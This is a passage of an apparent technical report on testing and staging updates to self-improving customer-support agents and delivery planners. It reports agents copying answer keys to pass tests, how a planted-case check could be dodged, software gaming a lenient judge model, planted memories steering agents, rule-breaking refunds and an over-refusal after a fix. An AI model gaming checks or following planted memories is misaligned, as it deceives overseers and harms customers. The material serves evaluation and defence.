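Keeta puts the current company rules into the agent's input in every conversation, so a rule change takes effect without new training. Inspecting live conversations against the new rule can catch cases where the agent fails to follow it. The simulation test for the next candidate also uses the latest rules.

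Keeta keeps each training case with the rules that applied at the time, so old cases remain useful. A refund on day 20 is correct under a 30-day rule but should be refused under a 14-day rule. Training on both cases encourages an agent to read the rule instead of memorizing what usually happens on day 20. If the help desk attached the new 14-day rule to the old case, it would mark a correct refund as an error and train the agent on a false correction. The idea is plausible, but its benefit has not been measured.

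Memories need the same care as training cases. A note that "day-20 returns get a refund" stays in memory after someone edits the rules, so the agent reads both the old note and the new rule. It may still follow the old note, since the models tested in MemEvoBench often gave unsafe answers even though their memories also contained correct information. The help desk could label each note with the rule it depends on, so that when the rule changes, the software can withhold the affected notes until someone has checked them.

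A planner that keeps updating a number has less trouble with outdated records. If it moves its travel time estimate a tenth of the way towards each new observation, and a new road permanently shortens the trip, about half the error is gone after seven trips. But this works only while vans keep making the trip. If the planner has stored a note that a road closes every market day, it sends no vans there on those days. If the market then moves to another town, the depot will never record that the road is open. An expiry date on the note would solve this by making the planner check again.

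### False records planted on purpose

Anyone who can add to a system's records can try to influence what it learns. A customer who wants easy refunds could open several accounts, make the same false claim from each and leave a good rating every time. These accounts would look like several satisfied customers who agree in the help desk's records. Xie, Guo and colleagues built some of their misleading memories this way, with several sources supporting the same bad advice. They also cite earlier research, *AgentPoison*, in which planted memories led agents to misuse their tools without anyone retraining the model.

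Xie, Guo and colleagues tested two defences. One was a written warning to question memories and reject unsafe advice. The other added tools with which the model could search the web and correct a misleading memory before answering. On the third question, the average shares of unsafe answers for the nine models were:

| Defence | Neutral conditions | User who praises risky answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 86% |
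| Written warning | 55% | 70% |
| Warning, web search and correction tool | 35% | 50% |

Adding the tools helped about as much as the warning had, but even the two together did not make the models safe. Part of the tools' benefit may come from the web search, which gave the models a source outside their memory. A help desk agent could similarly check a remembered lesson against the company rules and the parcel's tracking record, which customers can't edit. Most models also became worse at recognising misleading memories from one question to the next, so a company should not leave all the checking to the agent. A model that misjudges a memory could also use the correction tool to replace a true entry with a false one.

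The help desk can make the attack harder by checking lessons before they are saved to memory. If five good ratings are enough to create a lesson, one person with five accounts can create one. The help desk could require evidence other than ratings, such as the courier's confirmation that the parcels were lost, and have an employee approve any lesson that makes refunds easier. *MemEvoBench* did not test either measure. Its memories were in place from the start, so it doesn't show how many attempts a real customer would need.

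Outsiders can also plant malicious code in software that an agent turns into its own tools. Shao and colleagues hid such code in copies of eight popular software projects and asked agents to make tools from them. Across 371 samples, the most cautious of six models refused only 7.3% of the time. An explicit instruction to assess safety first raised this rate to 69%.

These experiments all involve language models, but a planner that learns only numbers can also learn from false data. In the earlier bullwhip example, each extra day of lead time adds an average day's demand, or 100 crates, to the planner's stock target. If a supplier delivers in two days but reports four, and the planner learns from those reports, the target rises by 200 crates. The planner orders the extra 200 crates at once, so the supplier sells more even though customer demand hasn't risen. The depot can prevent this by timing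 deliveries itself, from order to arrival.

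## Testing an update before release

A company can test a candidate version in four ways before it reaches any customer. The tests differ greatly in cost, so it makes sense to run the cheapest first and drop a candidate as soon as it fails one.

| Test | Main cost | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules checked by code | Writing the rules; running them is almost free | Mistakes that nobody wrote a rule for |
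| Replay of past cases | One run of the candidate per case | How people would have reacted to a different action |
| Simulation | Building a simulator, then a whole conversation or working day per case | How real customers differ from simulated ones |
| Estimation from logs | Little computing, but the live version must have varied its actions with real customers | The effect of actions that the live version never took |

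Testing an update can use far more tokens than producing it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes software that rewrites the instructions AI agents follow when reviewing contracts, compliance documents and program code. In one round with 100 test cases, diagnosing the failures, writing new instructions and grading them took about 15,000 tokens, while running the test cases took about 45 million.

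### Fixed rules checked by code

A rule in code gives the same result every time, however convincing an agent's explanation sounds. The depot's limit on van loads is one example. At the help desk, code can reject any refund that exceeds the order's value.

Wahi's software applies such rules to each proposed edit before a language model grades it. Code counts the changed instructions and added examples, searches the new text for commands to read files or run programs, and checks that the agent's output format is unchanged. The software rejects any edit that fails a check, even if the grading model would have approved it.

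Over about 50 rounds, the automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six had passed both the text rules and the grading model, and proved harmful only when the software reran the test cases. One cut the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Text rules are worth having because they take few resources to run, but nobody can tell from the text alone how the agent will behave.

Code can also check what an agent does during a test. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports on 2,160 simulated conversations with airline and retail customers, run on τ²-bench, an extension of the τ-bench benchmark described earlier. For each task, the benchmark's answer key shows whether the agent should change anything in the company's database, and a short program checked whether the agent had done so. For example, the program reported a failure if the agent cancelled a booking when the rules forbade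 it.

Someone has to decide in advance, for every test case, whether a change is right. The program also doesn't check what the change was, so at the help desk it would accept a $200 refund in place of a $20 one.

### Replaying past cases

In a replay, the candidate receives the records of a past case and makes its own decision. This works fairly well for a planner, as in Alibaba's tests of ordering rules, if the records show demand and not just sales.

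Conversations are harder to replay, because each message from the customer depends on what the agent said before. Suppose a customer answered "Monday's order" when the agent asked which parcel was missing. If the candidate asks for a photo instead, the recorded answer makes no sense. The help desk can still replay the conversation up to one decision and examine only the next reply. But as Jiang and colleagues point out, a test with a fixed message and a single reply can't show whether the agent solved the customer's problem or only said the right thing.

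A replay also needs correct answers to compare with, and records don't always contain them. Wahi's team used software to turn reviewers' comments into test answers, and because of a fault, it marked a contract without the required tax clauses as compliant. When the agent correctly flagged the missing clauses, the test counted this as an error. The software then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions to correct the supposed error. The help desk would run the same risk if it treated every refund in its records as correct.

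The candidate must also have no access to the expected answers. In Wahi's early tests, agents could open files, and some copied the expected answers from the saved results of earlier runs. They passed all 47 cases in one set of contract reviews. Without file access, the pass rate was 68.1%.

The copying was discovered when the agent reported an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no honest reviewer would do, but which matched an error in the answer key. Wahi now plants a case that an honest agent can't pass in each test set, and a perfect score triggers an investigation. An agent could evade this check by deliberately failing the planted case, though Wahi hasn't seen one do so.

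As with routing programs, a company has to test an update on cases that did not guide it. In Wahi's largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 cases that guided the rewriting and by 10.5 points on the 19 that did not. That is reasonable evidence that the improvement carried over to new cases. Most of the other sets had only four to eight cases that did not guide the rewriting, so a single case moves the result by 12 to 25 points.

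### Consistent but lenient judge models

Code can check whether a refund is within a limit, but it can't assess whether an explanation was clear. Companies use judge models for questions like that, and often for the simpler question of whether the agent handled the case correctly.

A judge model can be consistent and still be wrong. Im had GPT-4.1 mini judge every conversation twice. It gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of conversations, but agreed with the benchmark's check in only 56.2%. That check compares the final state of the database and the agent's required actions with an answer key. The judge model passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that failed the check.

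The benchmark can be wrong too, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 conversations by hand. Weighted to represent the full set, their labels suggest that 39.9% of all conversations were failures that the judge model passed, while only 1.8% were successes that it failed. In 11 of the 120, the agent had made a change that the company's rules forbade. The judge model passed all 11, even when it was given the rules. The strongest judge model in the study passed six of them without the rules. With the rules, it failed all 11, but it also failed most of the correct conversations, so it would have blocked good updates as well.

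Im's short program also caught all 11, which is to be expected, because it looks for unexpected changes and a conversation counted as one of the 11 only if the agent had made one. The two labellers found 53 conversations in which the agent had been wrong to change the data or wrong to leave it alone. The program caught 24 of these, the benchmark's check caught 40, and different versions of the GPT-4.1 mini judge caught between 6 and 9.

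Other research is more favorable to judge models. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), two runs of a GPT-5.5 judge agreed with people on 96% of 941 decisions. That judge was a newer model and graded separate criteria for each task, which is a narrower job than judging whether a whole conversation went well. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) compared four judge models on simulated complaints. They ranked the service agents in broadly the same order, with agreement of 0.767 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings.

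A company that only wants to know which of two versions is better may therefore be able to use a lenient judge model, as long as the model is equally lenient towards both. Assuming equal leniency is risky for the most serious mistakes. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that a simple correction can convert most judge models' scores to human ones, but that safety scores differ most from people's ratings.

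#### When the judge model becomes the target

A judge model's leniency does more damage when software searches for whatever the model rewards. In one of Wahi's experiments, the software found that the judge model was more likely to pass explanations containing certain technical terms, so it made the agent open every explanation with a stock passage full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects.

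Wahi tried to improve another judge model, which scored program code, by rewriting its grading instructions. Four rewrites did not make it agree with the reference scores more often. Making it write its reasons before its score raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. Most of the reference scores came from another model that the team had calibrated against engineers, so the figures only partly measure agreement with people. Wahi's evidence comes from one family of models and mostly from small sets of cases that the team ran once, so it shows that these failures happen but not how common they are in customer support.

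A help desk can test how reliable its judge model is by having employees label a sample of conversations that includes forbidden refunds, then counting how many of those the judge model passes. A general reliability figure may mislead. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains that some common statistics mostly reflect which responses the judge model had to score. In one example, the reliability figure was 0.52, and a judge that made no errors would have received the same figure.

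### A simulated conversation in CARE

Keeta avoids some of these problems by testing its agent in a simulation that records every action. When company rules change, software lists the situations that the new rules treat differently and writes a test case for each. Keeta then freezes the set of cases. The published results used the set of 559 cases mentioned earlier.

Two customers may both write that their orders haven't arrived, when one order is still on its way and the other is recorded as delivered. An agent that gives the same answer to everyone with a missing order can't handle both cases correctly.

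Before the conversation starts, the software divides the case so that each participant gets only the information it should have:

- The simulated customer has a goal, some initial knowledge and a few possible reactions. It can object that nothing came only after the agent or a card on the screen has told it that the order was delivered.
- The simulated order system holds the true state of the order. It carries out refunds and cancellations, and moves a clock forward when the customer has to wait for a review.
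- The agent has the company rules and its tools. It must look up the order to learn its status.

Neither the simulated customer nor the order system has access to the conditions for passing the test. Otherwise, the customer could give away the answer, or the order system could move towards the right result without any action by the agent. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes simulated customers that leak information, invent facts or leave early. These faults change the agent's task, even if its score stays the same.

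To pass a test case, an agent must take the required steps, do nothing forbidden and reach the right outcome. The outcome depends on the final state of the order, not on what the agent says. An agent that tells the customer "I've refunded you" fails if the order system never executed a refund. A case without enough evidence also counts as a failure.

The first two conditions matter because an agent can reach the right final state by breaking the rules. Im cites research on τ²-bench's airline tasks in which 8% to 17% of the changes agents made violated company rules, even though the database ended up correct. At the help desk, an agent might refund an eligible customer without first checking the customer's identity. That refund would be correct, but an agent that skips the check could later refund a stranger.

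### How real the simulated customers are

Jiang and colleagues have not yet measured how closely their simulated customers resemble Keeta's real ones. Studies of other simulators give reason for caution.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks. The models were more cooperative, tended to give all their details at once, and responded to the agent's mistakes by changing course instead of objecting. Agents succeeded more often with the models than with people. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to human customers, the best model scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers.

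The choice of simulator can affect a test result more than the update does. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that an agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Compared with tests with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, simulated tests underestimated the agent on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated customers were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

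Keeta uses the same simulated customer for every candidate, which removes much of this variation from the comparison. An error in the simulation can still distort the results if it affects one version more than the other. For example, the earlier help desk update asked so many questions that customers gave up. A simulated customer with endless patience would answer them all, and the update would look harmless.

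The people in these studies were also playing a role, and may have been more patient than customers with a real problem. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) avoids this by using 2,790 real conversations between a sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Chen gave a language model the start of a real conversation, asked it to write the customer's next message, and compared the result with what the customer had written. Among customers who did not buy, 25.1% of the real messages expressed resistance, but only 13.5% of the simulated ones did. When Chen told the model that it could lose interest, its simulations of customers who went on to buy lost interest too often.

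Selling a matchmaking service is different from answering complaints, so the gap may not be the same size in customer support. But a help desk could apply the same method to its own conversations to check whether its simulated customers complain, repeat themselves and give up as often as real ones.

### One average or several minimum conditions

Keeta's release gate combines two scores from the simulation, both in percent:

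combined score = ½ × [simulation accuracy + (100 − share of confirmed bad cases)]

A candidate update may move on to a comparison with live customers if its combined score is at least as high as the live version's. The fourth update had a simulation accuracy of 95.17% and 4.11% bad cases, for a combined score of 95.53. The fifth had 94.10% and 1.97%, for a combined score of 96.07. The fifth passed even though its accuracy was 1.07 points lower, because its share of bad cases fell by twice as much.

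A company that relied on either score alone could approve a useless agent. The version that immediately handed customers to human employees had a bad-case rate of only 1.88%, lower than any version Keeta released, because it did almost nothing and so made few mistakes. Its low simulation accuracy brought its combined score down to 56.61.

But an average also lets a drop in one kind of harm offset a rise in another. The formula gives a point of simulation failures the same weight as a point of confirmed bad cases, even though a simulation failure may be a wrong refund and a confirmed bad case may be a clumsy apology. Starting from the fifth update's scores, a candidate with no bad cases could pass with 92.1% accuracy, lower than any update so far.

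The alternative is to set a separate threshold for each measure. Jiang and colleagues do this when they define what Keeta's model must achieve to replace GPT-5.4. Under every set of company rules, its quality may fall below GPT-5.4's by no more than a fixed tolerance, it must not commit a greater number of serious violations, and it must cost less. They don't apply this definition to individual updates.

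Separate conditions can be too strict if they leave no room for chance. A gate that allowed no loss on either score from one version to the next would have rejected the second, fourth and fifth updates, the fourth because of a single simulated case. The gate therefore needs some tolerance, but it has to measure losses against a fixed standard. Otherwise they can add up, as they did for the agent that gradually stopped refusing forbidden refunds.

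At the help desk, the company could set one limit on forbidden refunds and another on wrongly refused refunds. It could then use an average to choose among the candidate updates that meet both limits.

### What a few hundred cases can show

Suppose a candidate pays no forbidden refunds in 559 test cases. If it really pays one in a share p of conversations, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^559, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/559, or 0.54%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test therefore can't rule out a rate of 0.54%, or 54 conversations a day at the help desk. To rule out more than one a day, the company would need about 30,000 cases without a failure.

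The calculation also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of real conversations. CARE's test cases are not a random sample, because the software writes them to cover the company rules. A rare situation may get as many cases as a common one, so the failure rate in the test does not predict the failure rate in live use.

The second calculation concerns the fifth update's loss of 1.07 points. The number of passed cases fell from 532 to 526. If the two runs are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

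√(0.9517 × 0.0483/559 + 0.9410 × 0.0590/559) ≈ 0.0135

or 1.35 percentage points. The loss is smaller than that, so it could easily be due to chance. The same applies to the gain in the combined score, which was about 0.54 points, with a standard error of roughly 0.85 if its two parts vary independently. A gate that only asks for a score at least as high as the live version's would pass an equally good candidate about half the time, and a slightly worse one almost as often.

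Because both versions faced the same cases, Keeta could learn more by comparing them case by case than by comparing totals. The published totals show a net loss of six cases, which could have happened in different ways. If six cases went from pass to fail and none went the other way, chance alone would produce a split that one-sided only about 3% of the time. If 26 cases got worse and 20 got better, the same net loss would be very weak evidence of a real decline.

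The third calculation applies to software that keeps trying. Let the gate be strict enough that a useless change has only a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts passes is then

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

A product such as Decagon's Autopilot, which revises a change until it passes, needs a release test that accounts for the number of attempts. If the company expects 20 attempts, it can lower the chance of passing by luck to 0.25% per attempt, which keeps the total chance below 5%. It can also reserve a set of cases for a single final test.

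Each revision responds to the last failure, so revisions are not really independent. This can improve them, but it can also teach the software to pass the test. Wahi allows three attempts per edit partly for this reason. The model that writes the edits has the objections to its earlier drafts, so a third draft may be better or may only be more likely to satisfy the grading model.

### Estimating results from the live version's logs

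The live version's records can show how a candidate might do with real customers before it serves any. The idea is to give more weight to past cases in which the live version happened to do what the candidate would do more often. The estimate is

estimated result = (1/n) × Σ [c(aᵢ)/l(aᵢ)] × rᵢ

Here n is the number of recorded cases, aᵢ is the action in case i, and rᵢ is its outcome. The live version chose aᵢ with probability l(aᵢ), and the candidate would choose it in the same situation with probability c(aᵢ).

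Suppose company rules allow the help desk to offer either a replacement or a refund for a damaged item. The live version chooses at random and offers a replacement 80% of the time. The candidate would offer a refund 80% of the time. The log contains 1,000 cases:

| Action | Live version | Candidate | Weight | Recorded cases | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 80% | 20% | 0.25 | 800 | 480 |
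| Refund | 20% | 80% | 4 | 200 | 160 |

The live version solved 640 of the 1,000 cases, or 64%. The estimate for the candidate is (480 × 0.25 + 160 × 4)/1,000, or 76%.

This estimate is less certain than it looks, because most of it comes from the 160 solved refund cases. Its standard error is about 4.5 percentage points, more than three times that of a real trial of the candidate with 1,000 customers. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) notes that such estimates vary most when the live version rarely chose the action being evaluated. If the live version had offered refunds only 1% of the time, each refund case would have a weight of 80.

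#### Releasing only on a lower bound

In 2015, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh proposed accounting for this uncertainty by calculating a lower confidence bound for each candidate, a value that the true result would fall below only with a small chosen probability. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes the usual release rule. The company releases the candidate with the highest lower bound if that bound is better than the live version's own result, and otherwise keeps the live version.

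With a 5% risk, the lower bound in the example is about 76 − 1.645 × 4.5, or 68.6%. If the company treats the live version's score of 64% as exact, the candidate passes. With only 100 cases in the same proportions, the estimate would still be 76%, but the bound would drop to about 53% and the company would keep the live version. Under Keeta's rule of comparing the scores themselves, the candidate would pass both times.

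How far a company can trust the bound depends on the method used to calculate it. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) lists three methods from the 2015 work: a mathematical inequality, a t-test and repeated resampling of the data. The t-test assumes that averages roughly follow a bell curve. Reweighted results often contain a few very large values, which can make that assumption inaccurate, so the researchers call candidates that pass the test only "semi-safe". Rare losses cause a similar problem. In the earlier example of the vans' slack, ten days without a delay would all show the same saving, so a t-test would report no uncertainty.

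Researchers have since adapted the rule. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) applies it to harm, releasing a candidate only if an upper bound on its expected harm is below a set limit. *SNPL* (2025) combines it with separate minimum conditions. It adjusts each candidate's lower bounds to account for choosing among many candidates, keeps only those whose bounds meet every condition, and picks the one with the best estimate for the main goal. This guards against both weaknesses described above, an average that hides a loss and a lucky pass after many attempts.

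#### Actions the live version never took

Reweighting fails if the live version never took an action that the candidate would take. Suppose the live version had offered a replacement in all 1,000 cases and solved 600. The formula would estimate the candidate's success rate at 0.2 × 60%, or 12%, as if every refund had left the customer's problem unsolved. No weight can correct this, because the log contains no refunds.

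A company can use a model to predict outcomes it has not observed. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation* combines such predictions with reweighting. In a simulated driving task, the combined method could accept updates that differed more from the live version than reweighting alone could accept. But for an action that nobody has tried, the result depends entirely on the prediction.

Whole conversations are also difficult to evaluate this way. When a case involves several decisions, their weights multiply, so ten decisions with a weight of 1.5 each have a total weight of about 58. A language model also rarely writes exactly the same reply twice, so few past replies match the candidate's. The method is more useful for choices between a few fixed options, such as whether to hand a customer to an employee or which of two vans to send. Even then, the live version must explore, in the sense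 described earlier, and record the probabilities of its choices.

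## Releasing an update in stages

Some effects of an update appear only when real customers or drivers deal with it. A company can limit the damage by first having the update make decisions that aren't carried out, and then letting it handle a small share of real cases. To find out whether the update is better than the live version, the company also has to assign cases to the two versions at random and compare the results.

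### Shadow running

In a shadow run, the candidate receives the same inputs as the live version and makes its own decisions. The software records those decisions without acting on them, so customers deal only with the live version. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* reports that over 75% of the company's critical online uses of machine learning include a shadow run.

A shadow run can reveal faults that old records don't, such as a field missing from today's data or slow replies at busy times. It also shows how often the two versions' decisions differ. If the help desk's candidate would pay refunds in 9% of conversations instead of 8%, a day's shadow run would show about 900 approvals against 800, and employees could read the cases where the decisions differed. An unusual day can't explain the gap, because both versions handle the same customers. Some differences will be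 due to chance, so the help desk should also run the live version twice on the same conversations to measure how often its own decisions differ.

Disagreement alone doesn't show which version is right. Uber's fully automatic form of shadow running mainly checks whether the predictions have shifted, but a better model's predictions should shift too. The depot can tell which forecast was better the same evening by comparing both with actual demand, unless it sold out. It can't do this for routes, because the van drives only the route that the live version chose. In a conversation, as in a replay, the comparison is valid only until the candidate first replies differently.

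The software must also block the candidate's actions. A shadow agent with working tools could pay every refund a second time.

### A small share of real cases

Salesforce's *When AI Agents Join the Customer Support Team* describes how the company introduced an agent on its help site in fall 2024. In the first week of a planned four-week rollout, Salesforce limited the agent to 10% of authenticated users. This produced fewer than 150 conversations, which the team reviewed by hand.

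Early conversations exposed errors that would have been hard to predict. When customers asked for help with their "live chat", a service Salesforce sells, the agent treated this as a request to talk to a person. It also recommended a competitor's product. After the team told it not to discuss competitors, it refused to answer a question about connecting Microsoft Teams. The fix had caused a new fault that testing only the original problem would have missed.

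A few weeks after the launch, chief executive Marc Benioff told the team it was being too conservative, and the team sped up the expansion. Salesforce says mistakes had become rare by then but gives no error rate. The first week alone could not have justified expansion, because an error that doesn't occur in 150 conversations could still affect up to about 2% of all conversations, or 200 a day at the help desk.

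Releasing an update to a small share of conversations first limits the cost of a serious failure. If an update made the help desk's agent refund everyone, the first day would cost $20,000 if the update handled 10% of conversations, compared with $200,000 if it handled all of them. A smaller fault would probably go unnoticed. With 1,000 conversations a day, a rise in the refund rate from 8% to 9% means 90 refunds instead of 80, and the daily number varies by about 9 by chance.

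### How many conversations a trial needs

To detect a change that small, the help desk has to assign customers to the two versions at random over the same period. If it assigned conversations instead, a customer whom one version refused could open a new chat and try the other.

If both versions serve equally many conversations, each needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)²

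Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refund rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For a rise from 8% to 9%, n is about 12,200, so the trial needs about 24,400 conversations in total.

With an unequal split, the candidate needs fewer conversations because the live version serves more:

| Candidate's share | Conversations it needs | Duration | Extra refunds during the trial |
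|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12,200 | 2.4 days | 122 ($2,440) |
| 10% | 7,100 | 7.1 days | 71 ($1,420) |
| 1% | 6,500 | 65 days | 65 ($1,300) |

Cutting the share from 10% to 1% hardly reduces the cost of this fault, because the trial takes nine times as long. The team that builds Fin, Intercom's support agent, advises running trials for whole weeks because Monday's customers differ from Saturday's. If the fault is real, a week at 50% would cost the help desk $7,000 in extra refunds, while a week at 10% would cost $1,400. The week at 10% would come very close to the required number of conversations, so it is the better choice here.

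The result would show only that the refund rate rose. Employees would still have to read a sample of the refunds to find out whether the additional ones were justified.

Fin's team also fixes the sample size and one main measure before a trial starts. If it stopped as soon as the numbers looked good, it would mistake chance fluctuations for successes. Because the team runs trials continuously, it accepts a false-alarm risk of less than 5%. At a 1% risk, the help desk would need about 18,200 conversations per version.

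The main measure for Fin is its resolution rate, the share of conversations that the agent resolves. A conversation can count as resolved without the customer confirming a solution, provided no human was needed afterwards, so the rate may include some customers who gave up. Making it harder to reach a person can also raise the rate. The team therefore also checks satisfaction, complaints and invented answers, and has held back changes that clearly raised the resolution rate but made hand-offs worse.

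### CARE's comparison with live customers

Keeta compared each version of its food-delivery agent with GPT-5.4 while both served customers in all seven regions. Satisfaction did not follow the combined score from the simulation:

| Version | Period in 2026 | Combined score | Satisfaction relative to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | July 30–August 11 | 93.29 | −4.57 points |
| Update 1 | August 11–18 | 94.39 | −8.02 points |
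| Update 2 | August 18–27 | 94.93 | −4.87 points |
| Update 3 | August 27–September 4 | 95.42 | −3.13 points |
| Update 4 | September 10–24 | 95.53 | +0.34 points |
| Update 5 | October 5–15 | 96.07 | +1.73 points |

The first update raised the combined score in simulation by 1.10 points, but the satisfaction gap widened by 3.45. A gain in simulation therefore may not carry over to customers, at least not at once. The wider gap doesn't show that the update made customers less happy, because it could be due to chance. Jiang and colleagues report a p-value of 0.03 for the first gap, which implies a standard error of about 2 points. If the second gap was about as uncertain, the change between them has a standard error of about 3 points, and chance alone would produce a change of 3.45 or more in either direction about a quarter of the time. The second period also lasted only a week, and the early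 periods had few ratings.

The same caution applies to the last two leads, because they are not statistically significant (p = 0.85 and 0.47). Jiang and colleagues conclude that the model has reached parity, but the last result is compatible with anything from about 3 points below GPT-5.4 to about 6 points above it. Keeta may still want to switch, because its own model cuts the serving cost per order by 70.5%. If Keeta can't accept a possible 3-point loss in satisfaction, it needs more ratings before switching.

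A trial takes longer when it relies on customer ratings, because most conversations aren't rated. In the earlier help desk example, customers rated 760 of 10,000 daily conversations, and about 8% of the ratings were bad. Detecting a rise to 9% would again take 12,200 observations per version, but only rated conversations would count. With customers split equally between the two versions, the trial would last 32 days instead of 2.4.

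Keeta's engineers made the software changes mentioned earlier for both models at once, so Jiang and colleagues consider the comparison within a period unaffected. The comparison is fair for the software in use at the time, but a repair can still help one model more than the other. If GPT-5.4 had coped better with a faulty tool, for example, fixing the tool would narrow the gap even if Keeta's model had not improved.

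Keeta could measure an update more directly by serving the old and new versions at the same time. It could then compare the two directly instead of subtracting two gaps measured in different weeks, each with its own chance error. The trial would also include effects that the simulation doesn't score, such as waiting time. After the fifth update, the median reply from Keeta's model was 27.7% faster than GPT-5.4's, and that speed may have pleased customers regardless of what the replies said.

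### Shared vans, stock and records

In logistics, assigning orders to two versions at random can give the wrong answer, however many orders the trial includes. Suppose the depot splits its orders this way between two versions that share the same 12 vans. The candidate assigns the nearest van as soon as an order arrives, while the live version waits a few minutes and has to choose from the vans that are left. The candidate's deliveries take 25 minutes and the live version's take 35. If either version ran alone, deliveries might take 30 minutes. The trial would then show a gain of 10 minutes that disappears when the candidate takes over.

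The same thing can happen with stock. If the candidate promises crates to its customers in the morning, the live version's customers face the shortages in the afternoon.

Sharing can also make a real gain look smaller. *Switchback Tests and Randomized Experimentation Under Network Effects at DoorDash* (Kastelman and Ramesh, 2018) gives an example from the American delivery company, which raises its delivery fee when it has too few couriers. If only half the customers see the higher fee, some of them order later, which frees couriers for everyone. Customers who pay the old fee also get their food sooner, so the difference between the groups understates the benefit of the higher fee.

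A help desk has a similar problem if a candidate hands off more conversations, because the queue for human employees grows for both groups.

Two self-improving versions can also affect each other if they share a memory. The live version then benefits from lessons the candidate collected, and the difference between them may shrink. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) calls this "symbiosis bias". Separate memories prevent it, but a candidate that handles 10% of the conversations then has only a ninth as many to learn from as the live version. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes weighting the pooled records by how likely each is to come from one version or the other. A simpler option is to stop both versions from learning during the trial. The trial then measures the effect of the update, but not how well the candidate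 would keep learning.

### Switchback trials

In a switchback trial, every order in a region uses the same version for a set period, so the two versions don't compete for the same vans at the same time. Software then picks the version for the next period at random, separately for each region.

DoorDash typically switches every 30 minutes in regions roughly the size of a city. Kastelman and Ramesh treat each combination of region and period as one observation, because deliveries made at the same time in the same place depend on each other. Thirty days of round-the-clock testing in one city therefore gives 1,440 observations, even if it covers 50,000 deliveries.

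DoorDash chose the period length by running long trials in which both "versions" were the same and measuring how the margin of error changed with the length. Shorter periods give more observations, but each one varies more. They also make it easier for one version to leave work to the other. A candidate that avoids long trips can look fast because the live version has to make those trips in the next period. DoorDash checks for this by counting how many deliveries each version handles. If the shares are not as expected, it restarts the trial with longer periods or larger regions.

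Even without such avoidance, each version starts with the vans where the previous one left them. This is called carry-over. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) assumes that the influence of earlier decisions fades exponentially. Suppose the share left after s minutes is e^(−s/10). Over a 30-minute period, the average share is

(10/30) × (1 − e^(−3)) ≈ 32%

The trial then shows only 68% of the true difference between the versions, so a candidate that saves 3 minutes per delivery would appear to save about 2. The paper's remedy is to discard the data from just after each switch. Dropping the first 10 minutes raises the estimate to about 2.5 minutes but loses a third of the data. Hour-long periods would raise the estimate by about the same amount but halve the number of observations.

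*Experimenting under Stochastic Congestion* (2023) points out that a company has to choose the length before the trial, when it may not know how long the carry-over lasts. For the depot's orders, it may last for days. If one version orders 120 crates and customers take 80, the next version starts with 40 crates it did not order. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) warns that when carry-over lasts about as long as the trial, the results usually vary too much to be useful. If the depot sold more than one product, it could instead assign each product to one version for months, but this works poorly for products that customers readily substitute for each other.

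Rare losses are hard to detect even without carry-over. In the earlier example, cutting the vans' slack either saves the depot $200 or loses it $2,800 on any one day, with an average loss of $100 a day. If the depot chose the schedule at random each morning, it would need about 640 days with less slack to detect the loss with the same error risks as above. The trial would last about three and a half years and make some 1,900 deliveries late. Fifty similar depots could finish in less than four weeks if their delays were independent, but a snowstorm might hit them all on the same day. Testing the reduced slack against past arrival times, as suggested earlier, is much faster.

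### When updates arrive faster than trials finish

Suppose the help desk's system proposes an update every day, and each needs a one-week trial. If the help desk tests them one at a time, 24 proposals are waiting after four weeks. Many may be out of date by then, because the system wrote them for a version the help desk has since replaced.

One answer is to test several updates together. Intercom's *Announcing Evals and Releases* describes a product that lets a company bundle changes to its agent, test the bundle against the current version and undo it in one step. A weekly bundle would let the help desk keep up with seven proposals. But a bundle that does well may still include a harmful change outweighed by six useful ones, and if the bundle does badly, the company doesn't know which change to remove.

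The help desk could also run several trials at once, assigning each customer separately in every trial. This works for unrelated changes, such as a new greeting and a faster order lookup, but not for two versions of the same refund instruction. In logistics, simultaneous trials can distort each other's results, and *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) treats this as a source of error alongside carry-over. Running more trials also produces more results that look good by chance, as repeated attempts at a release test do.

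If neither method is enough, the company must either have the system propose fewer updates or release some without a full trial. Uber retrains many of its models daily or weekly and makes shadow running a default part of retraining. Shadow running can catch a broken model, but not a slight decline in results that depend on how people respond.

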